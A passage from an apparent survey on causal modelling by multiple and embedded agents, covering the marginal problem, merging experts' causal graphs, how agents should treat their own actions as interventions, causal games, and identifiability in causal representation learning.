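Coarsening relates two models when one has all the detail of the other. More often, each agent knows something the other doesn't, and their variables only partly overlap. Statisticians call fitting such pieces together the marginal problem. Given probability distributions over overlapping sets of variables, they look for a joint distribution over all the variables that agrees with each of those distributions.

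Suppose a box has three lights, A, B and C. One agent always covers A and finds that B and C always differ, with one on and the other off. A second agent always covers B and finds the same for A and C, and a third always covers C and finds the same for A and B. Each light is on half the time when somebody watches it.

No joint distribution over the three lights fits all three reports. Each light has only two states, so if A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C match. At most two of the three pairs can therefore differ at once, so if all three pairs differ equally often, each differs at most two thirds of the time.

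We can fit the reports by adding a variable K for which light is covered. When K = A, a coin toss decides whether B is on, and C does the opposite. The other two cases work the same way. Each agent described the lights under a different intervention on K, so the reports did not contradict each other. If the agents had all watched on the same evenings with nothing covered, at least one report would have been false.

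In the larger model, moving the cover around the box must switch at least one light, an effect that nobody reported. We could open the box and look for a sensor. Bell experiments raise a similar problem, with the measurement settings in place of the cover, but there the influence would have to cross a long distance, and fine-tuning would have to hide it.

Adding a variable for who did what will reconcile any agents whose reports are about different actions. But the result may be little more than a list of their findings. The model of the lights needs no arrows between A, B and C, and the reports don't determine what would happen if somebody covered two lights at once. A planner gains from a combined model mainly when it predicts the results of combinations of actions that no single agent has tried.

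### What two studies imply together

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, study a version of the marginal problem for structural causal models. In their example, one study measures how a treatment affects recovery from a disease, another measures how a rare condition affects recovery, and nobody has studied the two together. Their main analysis assumes that the treatment and the condition are independent.

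Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of patients receive the treatment and half have the condition. Half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. But 90% of patients without the condition recover, compared with 10% of those who have it. The first study alone is compatible with a treatment that makes no difference to anyone, and also with one that determines whether each patient recovers, curing half of them and preventing the other half from recovering.

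The second study rules out most of this range. Among patients without the condition, the failure rates with and without treatment average 10%, so they add up to 20%. The treatment determines whether a patient recovers only if the patient would fail to recover in exactly one of the two cases, which can be true of at most 20% of these patients. The same reasoning about recoveries gives a limit of 20% for patients with the condition. A structural model in which the treatment determined half of all outcomes would therefore be false, even though it would fit the results of every possible experiment on treatment and recovery alone. Gresele and colleagues point out that we can refute such a model by adding variables, not just by collecting more data.

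The two studies still don't determine a single joint model. The treatment might have no effect on patients with or without the condition, or it might raise recovery from 80% to 100% among patients without the condition and lower it from 20% to 0% among patients with it. Both possibilities fit both studies, but a doctor treating a patient known to have the condition would need to know which is true. So two models can be compatible without containing enough information for a plan that uses both.

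The models may also describe their shared variables in different ways. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) extends the problem to models with different levels of detail. In a simpler case from *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), one model records a patient's temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. The combined model includes both variables and links them by the constraint F = 1.8C + 32 instead of a causal arrow.

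### Merging experts' models

A policymaker may have experts' causal models without the data behind them. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, set out when she can merge two such models. For each variable C that the models share, they look for one model that contains at least as much information about C as the other. The more detailed model dominates the simpler one with respect to C if:

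1. C's parents in the simpler model are the variables from that model that come most immediately before C in the detailed one.
2. In the detailed model, outside influences reach C only through those parents.
3. Setting the other shared variables to the same values always gives the same value of C in both models.

Two models are fully compatible if, for every shared variable, one of them dominates the other. To merge them, we take the equation for each shared variable from the model that dominates, and keep the equations for all the other variables.

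In the earlier example, one agent knew only that a switch warms a room, and the other knew that the switch does so by turning on a heater. If the heater always works and nothing else affects the room, the second model dominates, and merging adds the heater to the first agent's model. If the heater can break, the second condition fails, because a fault affects the room without going through the switch. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore allow a weaker kind of compatibility that holds only under default conditions, such as the heater working.

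The merged graph provably has no loops, and each expert's conclusions about the variables in their own model still hold, under the default conditions if there are any. The policymaker can also consider new interventions that combine variables from different models. In one example, an expert on domestic violence thinks that arrest policy affects the amount of violence, which affects victims' calls to the police, which affect arrests. Another expert thinks that violence affects arrests, which affect repeated violence through formal and informal sanctions. Given some assumptions about outside influences, the first model dominates for both violence and arrests, and the merged graph runs from arrest policy to repeated violence.

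Two experts on famine have incompatible models. Both believe that rainfall affects crop yields and that yields affect famine, but one thinks political conflict causes famine only by reducing yields, while the other thinks it causes famine directly and doesn't affect yields. If an aid agency kept yields steady during a war, the first expert would predict no extra famine and the second would predict some. They disagree about the result of the same action, so at least one of them is wrong, whatever their standpoints. Alrajeh and colleagues suggest that a policymaker assign each model a probability based on how reliable she thinks the expert is. She can also split incompatible models into parts and merge the parts that agree.

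Ann's and Ben's models of average prices are also incompatible, although each is right about its owner's actions. Models can therefore be incompatible because somebody is wrong about the world or because the shared variables are too coarse. To find out which, we need to describe an action precisely enough for both models to predict its result.

Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List had already proved that no rule for combining causal graphs satisfies all of a particular set of seemingly reasonable conditions. Alrajeh and colleagues merge only compatible models and argue that the one condition their rule violates is unreasonable.

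Agents can sometimes do without a merged model. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, divide a system into two sides that share only an interface. Each side may depend on itself and the interface, and the interface may depend only on itself. A change to how one side works then leaves everything known about the other side true, as long as the interface stays the same. For example, a farmer and a harbour master both depend on the weather, which neither of them affects. The farmer's model stays correct if the rules for closing the harbour change. But if closing the harbour changes the price of grain, the farmer's side depends on the harbour through that price, and the guarantee no longer applies. To know that the guarantee holds, somebody has to know enough about the whole system to rule out such dependencies.

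### A network of partial views

D'Acunto and Battiloro don't try to merge agents' models. They arrange them in a network and describe how causal knowledge travels through it:

1. Each agent has a structural causal model over its own variables. Its causal knowledge is the set of probability distributions that this model gives with no intervention and under every possible intervention.
2. Two agents have a link if their models share a coarser version that gives the right answers about interventions for both.
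3. To pass on a distribution, the first agent coarsens it to fit the shared model. The second agent then translates the result into its own variables.

Relative causal knowledge is one agent's knowledge from another agent's perspective. Suppose a hydrologist knows that 10 millimetres of rain fell on a northern plot and 30 on a southern plot of the same size. A farmer divides the same land into an eastern and a western half. Their shared model contains only the average, 20 millimetres, so the farmer might fill in 20 for each half. If he sent this back, the hydrologist would get 20 for each of her plots instead of 10 and 30. Knowledge that passes through several agents can lose more detail at each step, and two routes between the same agents can give different results.

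D'Acunto and Battiloro claim that it is ill-posed to ask for one true causal description, but their theorems don't prove this. They assume from the start that every causal model is subjective, and the theorems are about maps between the models, not the system the models describe. We could build a network of such models from a single global model by giving each agent a coarser version of it and linking agents whose versions have a common coarsening. Knowledge would still lose detail as it passed between agents, and what an agent received would still depend on the route. D'Acunto and Battiloro also allow the case where all the agents have the same model and pass on their knowledge unchanged.

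D'Acunto and Battiloro's example of a fall in a company's share price is also compatible with a global structure. Analysts blame market sentiment, managers an earnings report, institutional investors the risk of regulation, and small shareholders social media. D'Acunto and Battiloro treat these as different perspectives, none of which fully explains the fall, but one graph could include all four as causes. They also compare causal knowledge to measurements in physics that depend on a reference frame. Observers who move relative to each other measure different lengths and times, but they can convert their measurements without losing information, and physicists usually take them to be describing one spacetime.

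Agreement between every pair of linked agents does not guarantee that one model fits them all. D'Acunto and Battiloro expect a unified description to emerge when agents agree throughout the network, meaning that each agent is assigned a distribution and any two linked agents have the same distribution over what they share. The three agents who watched the lights meet this condition, because any two of them share one light and agree that it is on half the time, but no joint distribution over the lights fits all three reports. Although D'Acunto and Battiloro use continuous variables, the same problem arises with three brightness levels if every pair has a correlation of −0.9.

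Their first theorem also appears to be false as stated. According to the theorem, any mixture of two distributions that an agent's model can produce can also be produced by some soft intervention on that model. Suppose a model has two switches with no arrow between them and no common cause. One intervention turns both on and another turns both off. In an even mixture of the two resulting distributions, each switch is on half the time, but the switches always match. Producing this takes a common cause, such as a coin toss that sets both switches, and the soft interventions that D'Acunto and Battiloro allow can't add one. The proof averages the functions that generate the variables' values instead of the probabilities, which is like replacing a coin toss between 0 and 10 with a constant 5. The maps between agents still work without this theorem. But D'Acunto and Battiloro suggest that an agent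 mix its view with its neighbours' views, which could give it a distribution that its own causal graph rules out.

The claim is more convincing if it is only about the choice of variables. The hydrologist and the farmer divide the same land differently, and nothing about the rain makes either division the true one. But if they both put a rain gauge in the same corner, they should expect the same reading.

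## How should an agent model its own actions when it is part of the world?

When agents compare causal models, each agent can appear as a variable in another's graph, with causes like any other variable. When an agent plans, however, it removes the arrows into its own action and treats the choice as external to the system. An agent that is part of the world it models may have to treat its actions in both ways, and it will make mistakes if it confuses them.

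### The commuter's umbrella

A commuter usually carries an umbrella when she hears a forecast of rain. The state of the air affects both the forecast and the rain, so the graph is

rain ← air → forecast → umbrella

Suppose forecasters predict rain on 30% of days. It rains on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others. The commuter takes her umbrella on 90% of the days when they predict rain and on 10% of the others.

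| Probability of rain | With umbrella | Without umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour sees her leave | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| She decides without hearing the forecast | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| She decides after hearing a forecast of rain | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A neighbour who sees the commuter's umbrella should bring in his washing, because the umbrella is evidence of rain. But if the commuter planned with the neighbour's probabilities, she would leave the umbrella at home to prevent rain.

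The neighbour and the commuter can use the same graph. The neighbour multiplies all its factors, while the commuter drops the factor P(umbrella | forecast) when she compares her options. She can still accept that forecasts affect what she does. If she finds the umbrella in her bag at lunchtime and has forgotten the forecast, she can reason like the neighbour and expect rain with probability 0.66. Once she knows the forecast, dropping the factor makes no difference, because the forecast is the umbrella's only parent and the umbrella gives no further information about the rain.

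Philosophers describe the same contrast as two ways of supposing something. In *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026) say that someone who supposes an act in the indicative mood revises her beliefs as if she had learned that the act occurred, which may change her beliefs about what led to it. Someone who supposes it in the subjunctive mood keeps her beliefs about what led to the act and changes only her beliefs about what it affects. The neighbour needs indicative supposition, and the planner needs subjunctive supposition.

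A choice can have causes and still be a choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a forum post on agency, require only that a decision could go one way or another, even if somebody can predict it. Their example is Mr Jones, who can turn his sprinkler on or leave it off. They add that agency is relative to the variables in a model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model of the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. His agency depends on which of his actions the model includes, but whether water makes the grass greener does not.

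### Learning from one's own choices

The commuter knew which arrow to cut because she had the graph. An agent that starts without a graph needs another reason to treat its actions as interventions. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) look for such a reason in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*. They start with models that only assign a distribution of outcomes to each action, and ask what further assumptions would justify calling the actions interventions.

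Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, consider an agent that learns by acting and base their answer on what it can observe. In their example, a hockey or soccer player is close to the goal. The player and the goalkeeper are each injured half the time. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is injured.

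| Probability of a goal | After seeing a shot | After making the player shoot |
|---|---|---|
| For a coach who doesn't know the player's health | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| For a player who knows she is healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A coach who sees a player shoot can infer that the player is healthy, but a coach who orders the shot can't, because an injured player might now be the one shooting. Treating the two cases alike also causes errors in longer plans. Suppose a pass keeps the ball near the goal half the time, and the coach wants to evaluate a policy of shooting half the time and passing otherwise. Using the scoring rate from observed shots gives a 1/3 chance of a goal, but the correct chance is 1/6.

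The player avoids this mistake because her observations include every direct cause of her action, a condition that Schulte and Poupart call action sufficiency. They prove that under this condition, observing an action and intervening to set it give the same probabilities, as in the earlier case of an agent that picks its actions from its own history.

They argue that an agent usually meets the condition when it learns online, by acting in the environment itself, because the policy that produces the data uses the same observations as the policy the agent is learning. This rules out hidden common causes of actions and rewards. Rewards also can't cause the actions that lead to them, because they come afterward.

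An agent can also learn from somebody else's data if nothing relevant is hidden. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began by training on games between human masters, in which both the players and the program could see the whole board.

The weak point is the premise that an agent is "transparent to itself". Suppose the commuter's knee aches when the air pressure falls, and without noticing why, she takes her umbrella more often on those days. Even if she records every forecast, her data will show more rain on days when she carried an umbrella than on other days with the same forecast, because she couldn't observe one of the causes of her choices. A program that computes its actions from stored inputs is in a better position if it keeps those inputs. If the commuter recorded only umbrellas and rain, without the forecasts, her data would mislead her as much as it would mislead her neighbour.

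*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses a stricter condition, under which an action counts as do(X = x) if the agent sets X independently of X's usual causes and of random influences on X. The commuter doesn't meet this condition when she follows the forecast, but she can still use her data if she accounts for the forecast. The condition is helpful for language-model agents, which act by running code or writing to a database. These actions can meet it, but rephrasing a question to the same language model doesn't, because the process that the agent is studying also carries out the "intervention".

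As with the robot and the two doors, such data can't answer every question about what would have happened. A player who passed can use them to estimate how a shot would have turned out, but Schulte and Poupart show that she also needs a causal model if she takes into account that the attack failed.

An agent can also go wrong after it has finished learning. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed that sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a record, make mistakes when they treat their own actions as evidence. For example, a sequence model might learn from a diary that records the commuter's umbrellas and the weather but not the forecasts, and then take over her decisions by continuing the diary. When the commuter herself records taking an umbrella, the probability that rain was forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.79. If the model makes the same update after generating "umbrella"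 itself, it will predict rain with probability 0.66, although it has no access to the forecast and the true probability is 0.31. It may then close the windows and treat that as further evidence of rain.

To avoid this, the agent should leave the probability of a rain forecast at 0.30 after its own action and change it only when it gets information about the weather. In *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, Ortega describes Bayesian probability theory as a model of a passive observer and concludes that a model of an interactive agent has to treat actions as causal interventions. In practice, the diary has to record who chose each action, because the same word is evidence about the weather if someone else chose the action but not if the agent did.

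### When other agents respond

Unlike the weather, other agents may change their behaviour because somebody has a new plan. *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced causal games to deal with this. They extend the causal influence diagram to several agents, each with its own decisions, utilities and policy. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

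*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses an example from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and a firm that can see only the worker's education decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker. University lowers a hard-working person's payoff by 1 and a lazy person's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

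Suppose half of workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. The firm can't tell which graduates are hard-working, but it gains 0.5 on average by hiring one and would lose 0.5 on average by turning one away. If the university then closes and the firm keeps its old rule, nobody gets a job. If the firm learns of the closure before it sets its rule, it hires everyone, because hiring a random worker still gains it 0.5 on average. So do(education = none) can reduce the chance of a job from 1 to 0 or leave it at 1, depending on whether the firm knows about the closure when it sets its rule.

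Hammond and colleagues call the closure a pre-policy intervention if it comes before the agents choose their policies, and a post-policy intervention if it comes after. Mishra and colleagues extend this to cases where only some agents know about an intervention.

To keep track of who can adapt, these models add a mechanism node for every variable. A decision's mechanism node holds the agent's policy, and any other variable's holds the probabilities of its values given its parents. For instance, replacing Mr Jones's lawn with grass that needs less water changes the grass's mechanism node, and an arrow from that node to his policy shows that he may water less. Arrows between mechanisms can form loops, as they do for the workers and the firm, whose best policies depend on each other.

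The job market also has an equilibrium in which nobody studies and the firm hires everyone. The graph and the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the workers and the firm will reach, so Hammond and colleagues ask what would happen in every equilibrium. A defender of the global view can say that a complete causal structure would include people's actual policies, since these are also facts about the world. But a planner that knows only the graph may still be unable to predict the result of its own action, and a transition kernel it learned from experience may fail as soon as the others hear about its plans.

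Others sometimes respond to an agent's policy before the agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* discusses Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's suggestion that evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same formula for expected utility and disagree only about whether the act is an intervention.

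If the predictor is right 90% of the time and the agent treats its act as evidence, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. If the agent treats its act as an intervention, the act doesn't change the probability that the closed box is full. If that probability is 0.5, the expected values are $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

Mechanism nodes make the disagreement more precise. The agent's policy influences both the prediction and the act. Changing the act after the prediction leaves the money where it is, while changing the policy before the prediction changes what the predictor does. Both schools could accept these two statements, which follow from the same graph. But the graph doesn't determine which of the two an agent facing the boxes should base its choice on.

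### Probabilities for one's own choices

Evidential decision theory conditions on each option, which seems to require the agent to assign each one a probability. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have probabilities for the options it is deliberating about. One argument for their position concerns bets, which philosophers often use to measure how strongly someone believes something. Suppose a commuter would pay $1 to avoid carrying her umbrella, and someone offers her a $5 ticket that pays $10 if she carries it. She can buy the ticket, carry the umbrella and come out $4 ahead. Her decision to buy therefore shows that the ticket gave her a reason to take the umbrella, but not how likely she was to take it before the offer.

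Alan Hájek and other philosophers reply that an agent may have a probability even if bets can't measure it. This seems to answer the argument about bets, since a small cup of water has a temperature even if the thermometer warms it. The commuter may know from experience that she takes her umbrella on nine out of ten days when rain is forecast, and still think about whether to take it today. Price's view of deliberation supports the other side, because a person who treats her choice as open can't also use it as a sign of what has already happened.

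A planner with a causal graph can evaluate an action without predicting whether it will take it. The truncated product leaves out the umbrella's factor, so the probability of rain given do(umbrella) is 0.31 whether the commuter is 99% sure she will take the umbrella, 1% sure or has no opinion. Similarly, a decision variable in a causal game has no distribution until its agent chooses one. But if the commuter is certain that she will leave the umbrella at home, the conditional probability P(rain | umbrella) has a zero in its denominator, so she can't use it to evaluate taking the umbrella.

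Agents need to predict some of their own actions. For example, whether the commuter should buy a better umbrella depends on how often she will carry it. But Spohn and Levi's objection applies only to the options she is considering now, so she can estimate next month's choices without deciding whether the objection is right.

### Interventions as ordinary probabilities

If the do-operator always represented an influence from outside the world, an agent inside the world could never perform an intervention. Several researchers have shown how to replace the operator with ordinary probabilities over more variables. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, an older paper on causal networks, adds a force variable F for each variable in the graph. For the commuter's umbrella, F would be idle, do(take) or do(leave). When F is idle, the umbrella depends on the forecast as usual. The other two values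 fix whether the commuter takes the umbrella, regardless of the forecast. The probability of rain given F = do(take) is then an ordinary conditional probability, equal to 0.31. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general thesis that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

A more ambitious proposal comes from Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, who argue that causal inference needs no special notation if we follow the rule "always write down the probability of everything". Their example is aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches also last longer. If Z is the severity, T the dose and Y the duration, then, apart from random variation,

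T = Zᵃ and Y = Zᵇ / Tᶜ

Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate this with a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1. With these values, doubling a given person's dose halves the duration of their headache. But a person whose headache is twice as severe takes about 2.8 times as much aspirin and still has a headache for about 2.3 times as long, so someone who looked only at doses and durations would conclude that aspirin prolongs headaches.

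To get the right answer, they write one joint distribution for two worlds, one in which people choose their own doses and another in which somebody assigns the dose without regard to severity. The two worlds share the parameters that describe how severity and dose affect duration, so we can use data from the first to learn about the second. On this account, do(T = t) is shorthand for the second world.

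Mlodozeniec and colleagues' approach works, and they don't claim that causal tools are useless, but it removes only the causal notation. The causal knowledge is now in the assumption that aspirin works the same way in both worlds while the rule for choosing a dose changes. Someone who believed that barometers drive air pressure could also write a joint distribution for two worlds, holding different parts constant, and it would be equally valid as probability theory.

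The force variable, F, depends on a similar assumption. Like an intervention in Woodward's sense, F has to be independent of the other causes of rain. It isn't if the commuter's husband makes her take the umbrella whenever the sky looks dark, but it can be if he decides by tossing a coin, even though the coin is part of the world. This partly answers Pearl's remark that interventions disappear from a model of the whole universe. However, the coin also has causes in a complete physical description, and it may be independent of the weather only in a coarser description.

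### Dividing up the possibilities

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has tried to start further back, without assuming a boundary between agent and world or an order among variables. In his theory of Cartesian frames, a frame consists of a set of things an agent might do, a set of ways its environment might be, and a function that gives a possible world for each combination. If the commuter can look out of the window before she leaves, her frame is:

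| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |
| Never take it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry |
| Take it only when dry | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry |

The commuter can observe the rain because, for any two of her options, she also has the option of doing one if it rains and the other if it doesn't. Without the last two rows, she would have to choose without observing the rain. The frame does not represent how she sees it.

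An agent therefore can't observe what it controls. If the commuter could both control and observe, in this sense, whether she takes the umbrella, she would have the option of taking it if she doesn't take it and leaving it if she does, which is impossible. This separation between what she observes and what she controls resembles Price's division between Fixtures and Options. It also limits what she can know about a pending choice, because she can't base the choice on an infallible observation of it.

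The four possible worlds don't require us to put the commuter in the rows. We could swap the rows and columns and treat the weather as the agent, or treat the commuter and her husband as a single agent that chooses for both. The boundary between agent and environment therefore depends on the frame, but a frame can still be wrong about the world. For example, a frame in which the commuter could make it rain would misdescribe what she can do.

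Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets does something similar for the order of variables. It starts with a finite set of possibilities and looks for ways to factor it, meaning to choose variables so that every combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility. The barometer's pressure and needle have four possible states:

| | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 0.18 (needle right) | 0.02 (needle wrong) |
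| Pressure high | 0.08 (needle wrong) | 0.72 (needle right) |

Any two of these three variables identify a state: the pressure, the needle's position and whether the needle is right. The variables in a factorisation must also be independent. The pressure and whether the needle is right are independent, because the needle is right 90% of the time at either pressure. The needle's position is not independent of the pressure. It is also not independent of whether the needle is right, because the needle is right 69% of the time when it reads low and 97% of the time when it reads high. The only two-variable factorisation that fits therefore uses the pressure and whether the needle is right.

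In this factorisation, the factors are the pressure and the barometer's accuracy, and the needle's position depends on both. Garrabrant counts one variable as earlier than another if the factors that determine the first are only some of those that determine the second, so the pressure comes before the needle. We can work out this order without touching the barometer or watching it over time. Methods that test only for independence between the pressure and the needle can't determine the order, because they don't include accuracy as a variable.

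The order depends on how we factor the possibilities, but the probabilities rule out the factorisation that would put the needle first. This inference is fragile because it assumes that an exact independence isn't a coincidence and requires equal error rates. If the needle were wrong on 5% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, no pair of the three variables would be independent, and we couldn't determine the order from these four probabilities.

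## Will different learners arrive at the same variables and the same graph?

Garrabrant's method finds an order among variables once somebody has listed the possible states. A robot that learns from a camera has no such list. It receives thousands of pixel values and has to work out that they show a needle and a sky. Two robots could do this differently, and then they wouldn't have the same variables to draw arrows between.

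### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover hidden variables and their causal graph from raw data. In the set-up that Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, describe, hidden variables Z₁, …, Zₙ influence one another according to a graph, and an unknown function g turns them into the data X that the learner sees:

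X = g(Z)

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a learner has to find out which hidden variables it can tell apart using the data before it can investigate which of them causes which. In one of the paper's examples, the hidden variables are the joint angles of a robot arm and the data are photographs of the arm.

Nothing in the photographs shows whether an angle is in degrees or radians, or which joint is number one. Researchers therefore call the variables identifiable if every learner that fits the data must find the same ones up to relabelling and rescaling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives a general definition, in which learned variables Z match the true variables Z* if

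Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)) for every j

Here π reorders the variables, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. When g is linear, ψⱼ usually just rescales its variable. The definition allows a switch from degrees to radians, but not a learned variable that mixes the elbow's angle with the shoulder's. A weaker definition requires only that blocks of variables match, so a learner could recover the two angles together without separating them.

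### Two robots in one house

Suppose a house has two rooms whose temperatures are z₁ and z₂ degrees above their usual values, where z₁ and z₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Nobody observes z₁ or z₂ directly, but one gauge in the hall shows 2z₁ + z₂ and another shows z₁ + 2z₂.

The joint probability density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², so a plot of many days is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. As a result, the scaled sum and difference,

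s = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and d = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

are also independent standard normal variables. In terms of s and d, the gauges show (3s + d)/√2 and (3s − d)/√2. Someone who only watches the gauges can't tell whether the hidden variables are two room temperatures or an overall warmth and an imbalance.

One robot has a heater in each room. Another has a boiler that warms both rooms equally and a fan that moves heat from the second room to the first.

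| Action | z₁ | z₂ | s | d | First gauge | Second gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater in first room | +1 | 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +2 | +1 |
| Heater in second room | 0 | +1 | +0.71 | −0.71 | +1 | +2 |
| Boiler | +1 | +1 | +1.41 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Fan | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1.41 | +1 | −1 |

If each robot looks for variables that its actions move one at a time, the heater robot will learn z₁ and z₂, and the boiler robot will learn s and d. Both will draw a graph with two variables and no arrow, and both will predict the effects of their own actions correctly. But relabelling and rescaling can't turn one robot's variables into the other's, because s depends on both rooms.

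The robots still don't disagree about the house. The formulas for s and d are an invertible linear map from one robot's variables to the other's, so the heater robot can use them to work out what the boiler will do to both rooms. Ann and Ben couldn't do this with average prices, because averaging had discarded information.

The ambiguity depends on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that separate coin tosses decide whether each room is one degree too warm or one degree too cold. Then d is 0 whenever s isn't, so s and d are no longer independent. A learner that looks for independent variables will now choose the room temperatures, whatever actions it has. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, is based on this idea, but it needs g to be linear. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that with no restriction on g, infinitely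 many mixtures of independent hidden variables fit the same data.

### How many interventions a learner needs

Interventions can identify the variables even if they are normally distributed. Suppose a new thermostat in the first room cuts the standard deviation of z₁ to a tenth of what it was. The room temperatures remain independent, but s and d now have a correlation of −0.98. A learner that knows the thermostat changed just one hidden variable can rule out s and d.

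In 2023 Squires and colleagues studied the case where the hidden variables influence one another linearly and g is linear. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), they proved that one hard intervention on each hidden variable is enough to recover everything, and that in the worst case a learner needs that many. Varici and colleagues extend the first result to hidden variables that influence one another in any way, as long as g is linear.

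Soft interventions reveal less than hard ones, because they don't cut a variable off from its causes. Suppose pressure P influences cloud cover C by the equation C = aP + noise. A learner might mistakenly replace C with C′ = C − bP, for some number b. Then C′ = (a − b)P + noise, which has the same form, so the learner can describe any change in a or in the noise equally well with C′. A hard intervention on cloud cover would expose the mistake, because it would make C independent of P but not C′. With linear influences and one soft intervention on each variable, a learner can find out which variables are upstream of which, but not which influences are direct.

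Varici and colleagues prove that if g can be any smooth, invertible function, two different hard interventions on each hidden variable are enough, along with data from the undisturbed system. The two interventions give the variable different distributions and leave everything else alone. The difference between the two datasets therefore involves only one variable in the right coordinates, but usually several in the wrong ones. Their algorithm looks for the coordinates in which these differences involve the fewest variables. Unlike an earlier theorem, theirs doesn't require the learner to know which two interventions had the same target.

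Newer results allow interventions that change several variables at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that in the linear case the number of interventions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. The learner doesn't have to know the targets, but each intervention must hold its targets constant. For any two variables, one intervention must also affect the first and not the second, and another must do the opposite. The boiler and the fan would fail this condition for the room temperatures, because each affects both rooms. Six interventions can meet it for 20 variables, if each variable is a target of a different set of three. The learner also needs data in which the noise has changed by a different factor for each variable.

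*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can recover the whole graph from soft changes to unknown groups of variables, even when g isn't linear. This requires that every hidden variable be a function of its parents plus normally distributed noise, and that the environments differ enough. For the chain pressure → clouds → storms, the conditions require more than a dozen environments. The variables remain slightly ambiguous, because a learned variable can include any parent that also directly influences all of the variable's children. In the chain, the learner would recover pressure and clouds separately, but its storm variable could be a mixture of storms and clouds.

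All these theorems assume that the interventions act on a true set of hidden variables. In the house, a thermostat that controlled the average temperature would have led the same learner to s and d. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes more generally that the available interventions determine how much ambiguity remains. This fits the agent-relative view if the interventions are an agent's own actions. But the learner doesn't have to perform them, and two learners with the same data and assumptions would recover the same variables even if they could perform different actions.

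A planner may not need the hidden variables. Varici and colleagues show that if a learner has data on interventions that each change one hidden variable, it can predict the results of new combinations of those interventions directly from the observed data.

### Agents that need the same distinctions

Learners might also converge because they have the same tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which showed how to recover a transition kernel from an agent's bets, also has a result (Corollary 5) about what two agents must remember when they bet on the same tests, such as whether there will be a storm tomorrow.

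We first choose a margin γ, say 0.2. For each history and test, the right answer is "yes" if the probability is at least 0.7, "no" if it is at most 0.3, and "undecided" otherwise. The corollary then makes these assumptions about both agents:

- Their average regret on the tests approaches zero.
- They store two histories in the same way whenever the answers to every test are the same.
- Whenever two histories differ in their answers, the tests include some on which one history calls for "yes" and the other for "no".

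Under these assumptions, the agents divide the histories into the same groups. If three histories give storms probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, both agents will store the first two alike and the third differently. One agent might label the groups 1 and 0 and the other "wet" and "dry", but we can translate between the labels without error. The guarantee covers only the histories on which we evaluate the agents.

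Low regret forces the agents to make these distinctions, but the second assumption stops them from making any others. Without it, an agent with spare memory could also record the colour of the sky. The third assumption is demanding too. If the probability of a storm is 0.5 after one history and 0.9 after another, some other test must require opposite answers after the two histories.

Agents that make the same distinctions may still have different variables. Suppose the tests require four memory states, one for each combination of low or high pressure with an east or west wind. One agent might store the pressure and the wind. Another might store the pressure and whether the day "matches", meaning low pressure with an east wind or high pressure with a west wind. Each can work out what the other has stored, so their memories are equivalent under the corollary, although the second agent has no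 separate variable for the wind.

### Hidden variables that translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a different argument for convergence, which doesn't mention tasks. They ask when one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another agent's, even without knowing what variables the other uses. They assume that both agents make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know either agent's hidden variable. They call this second condition mediation.

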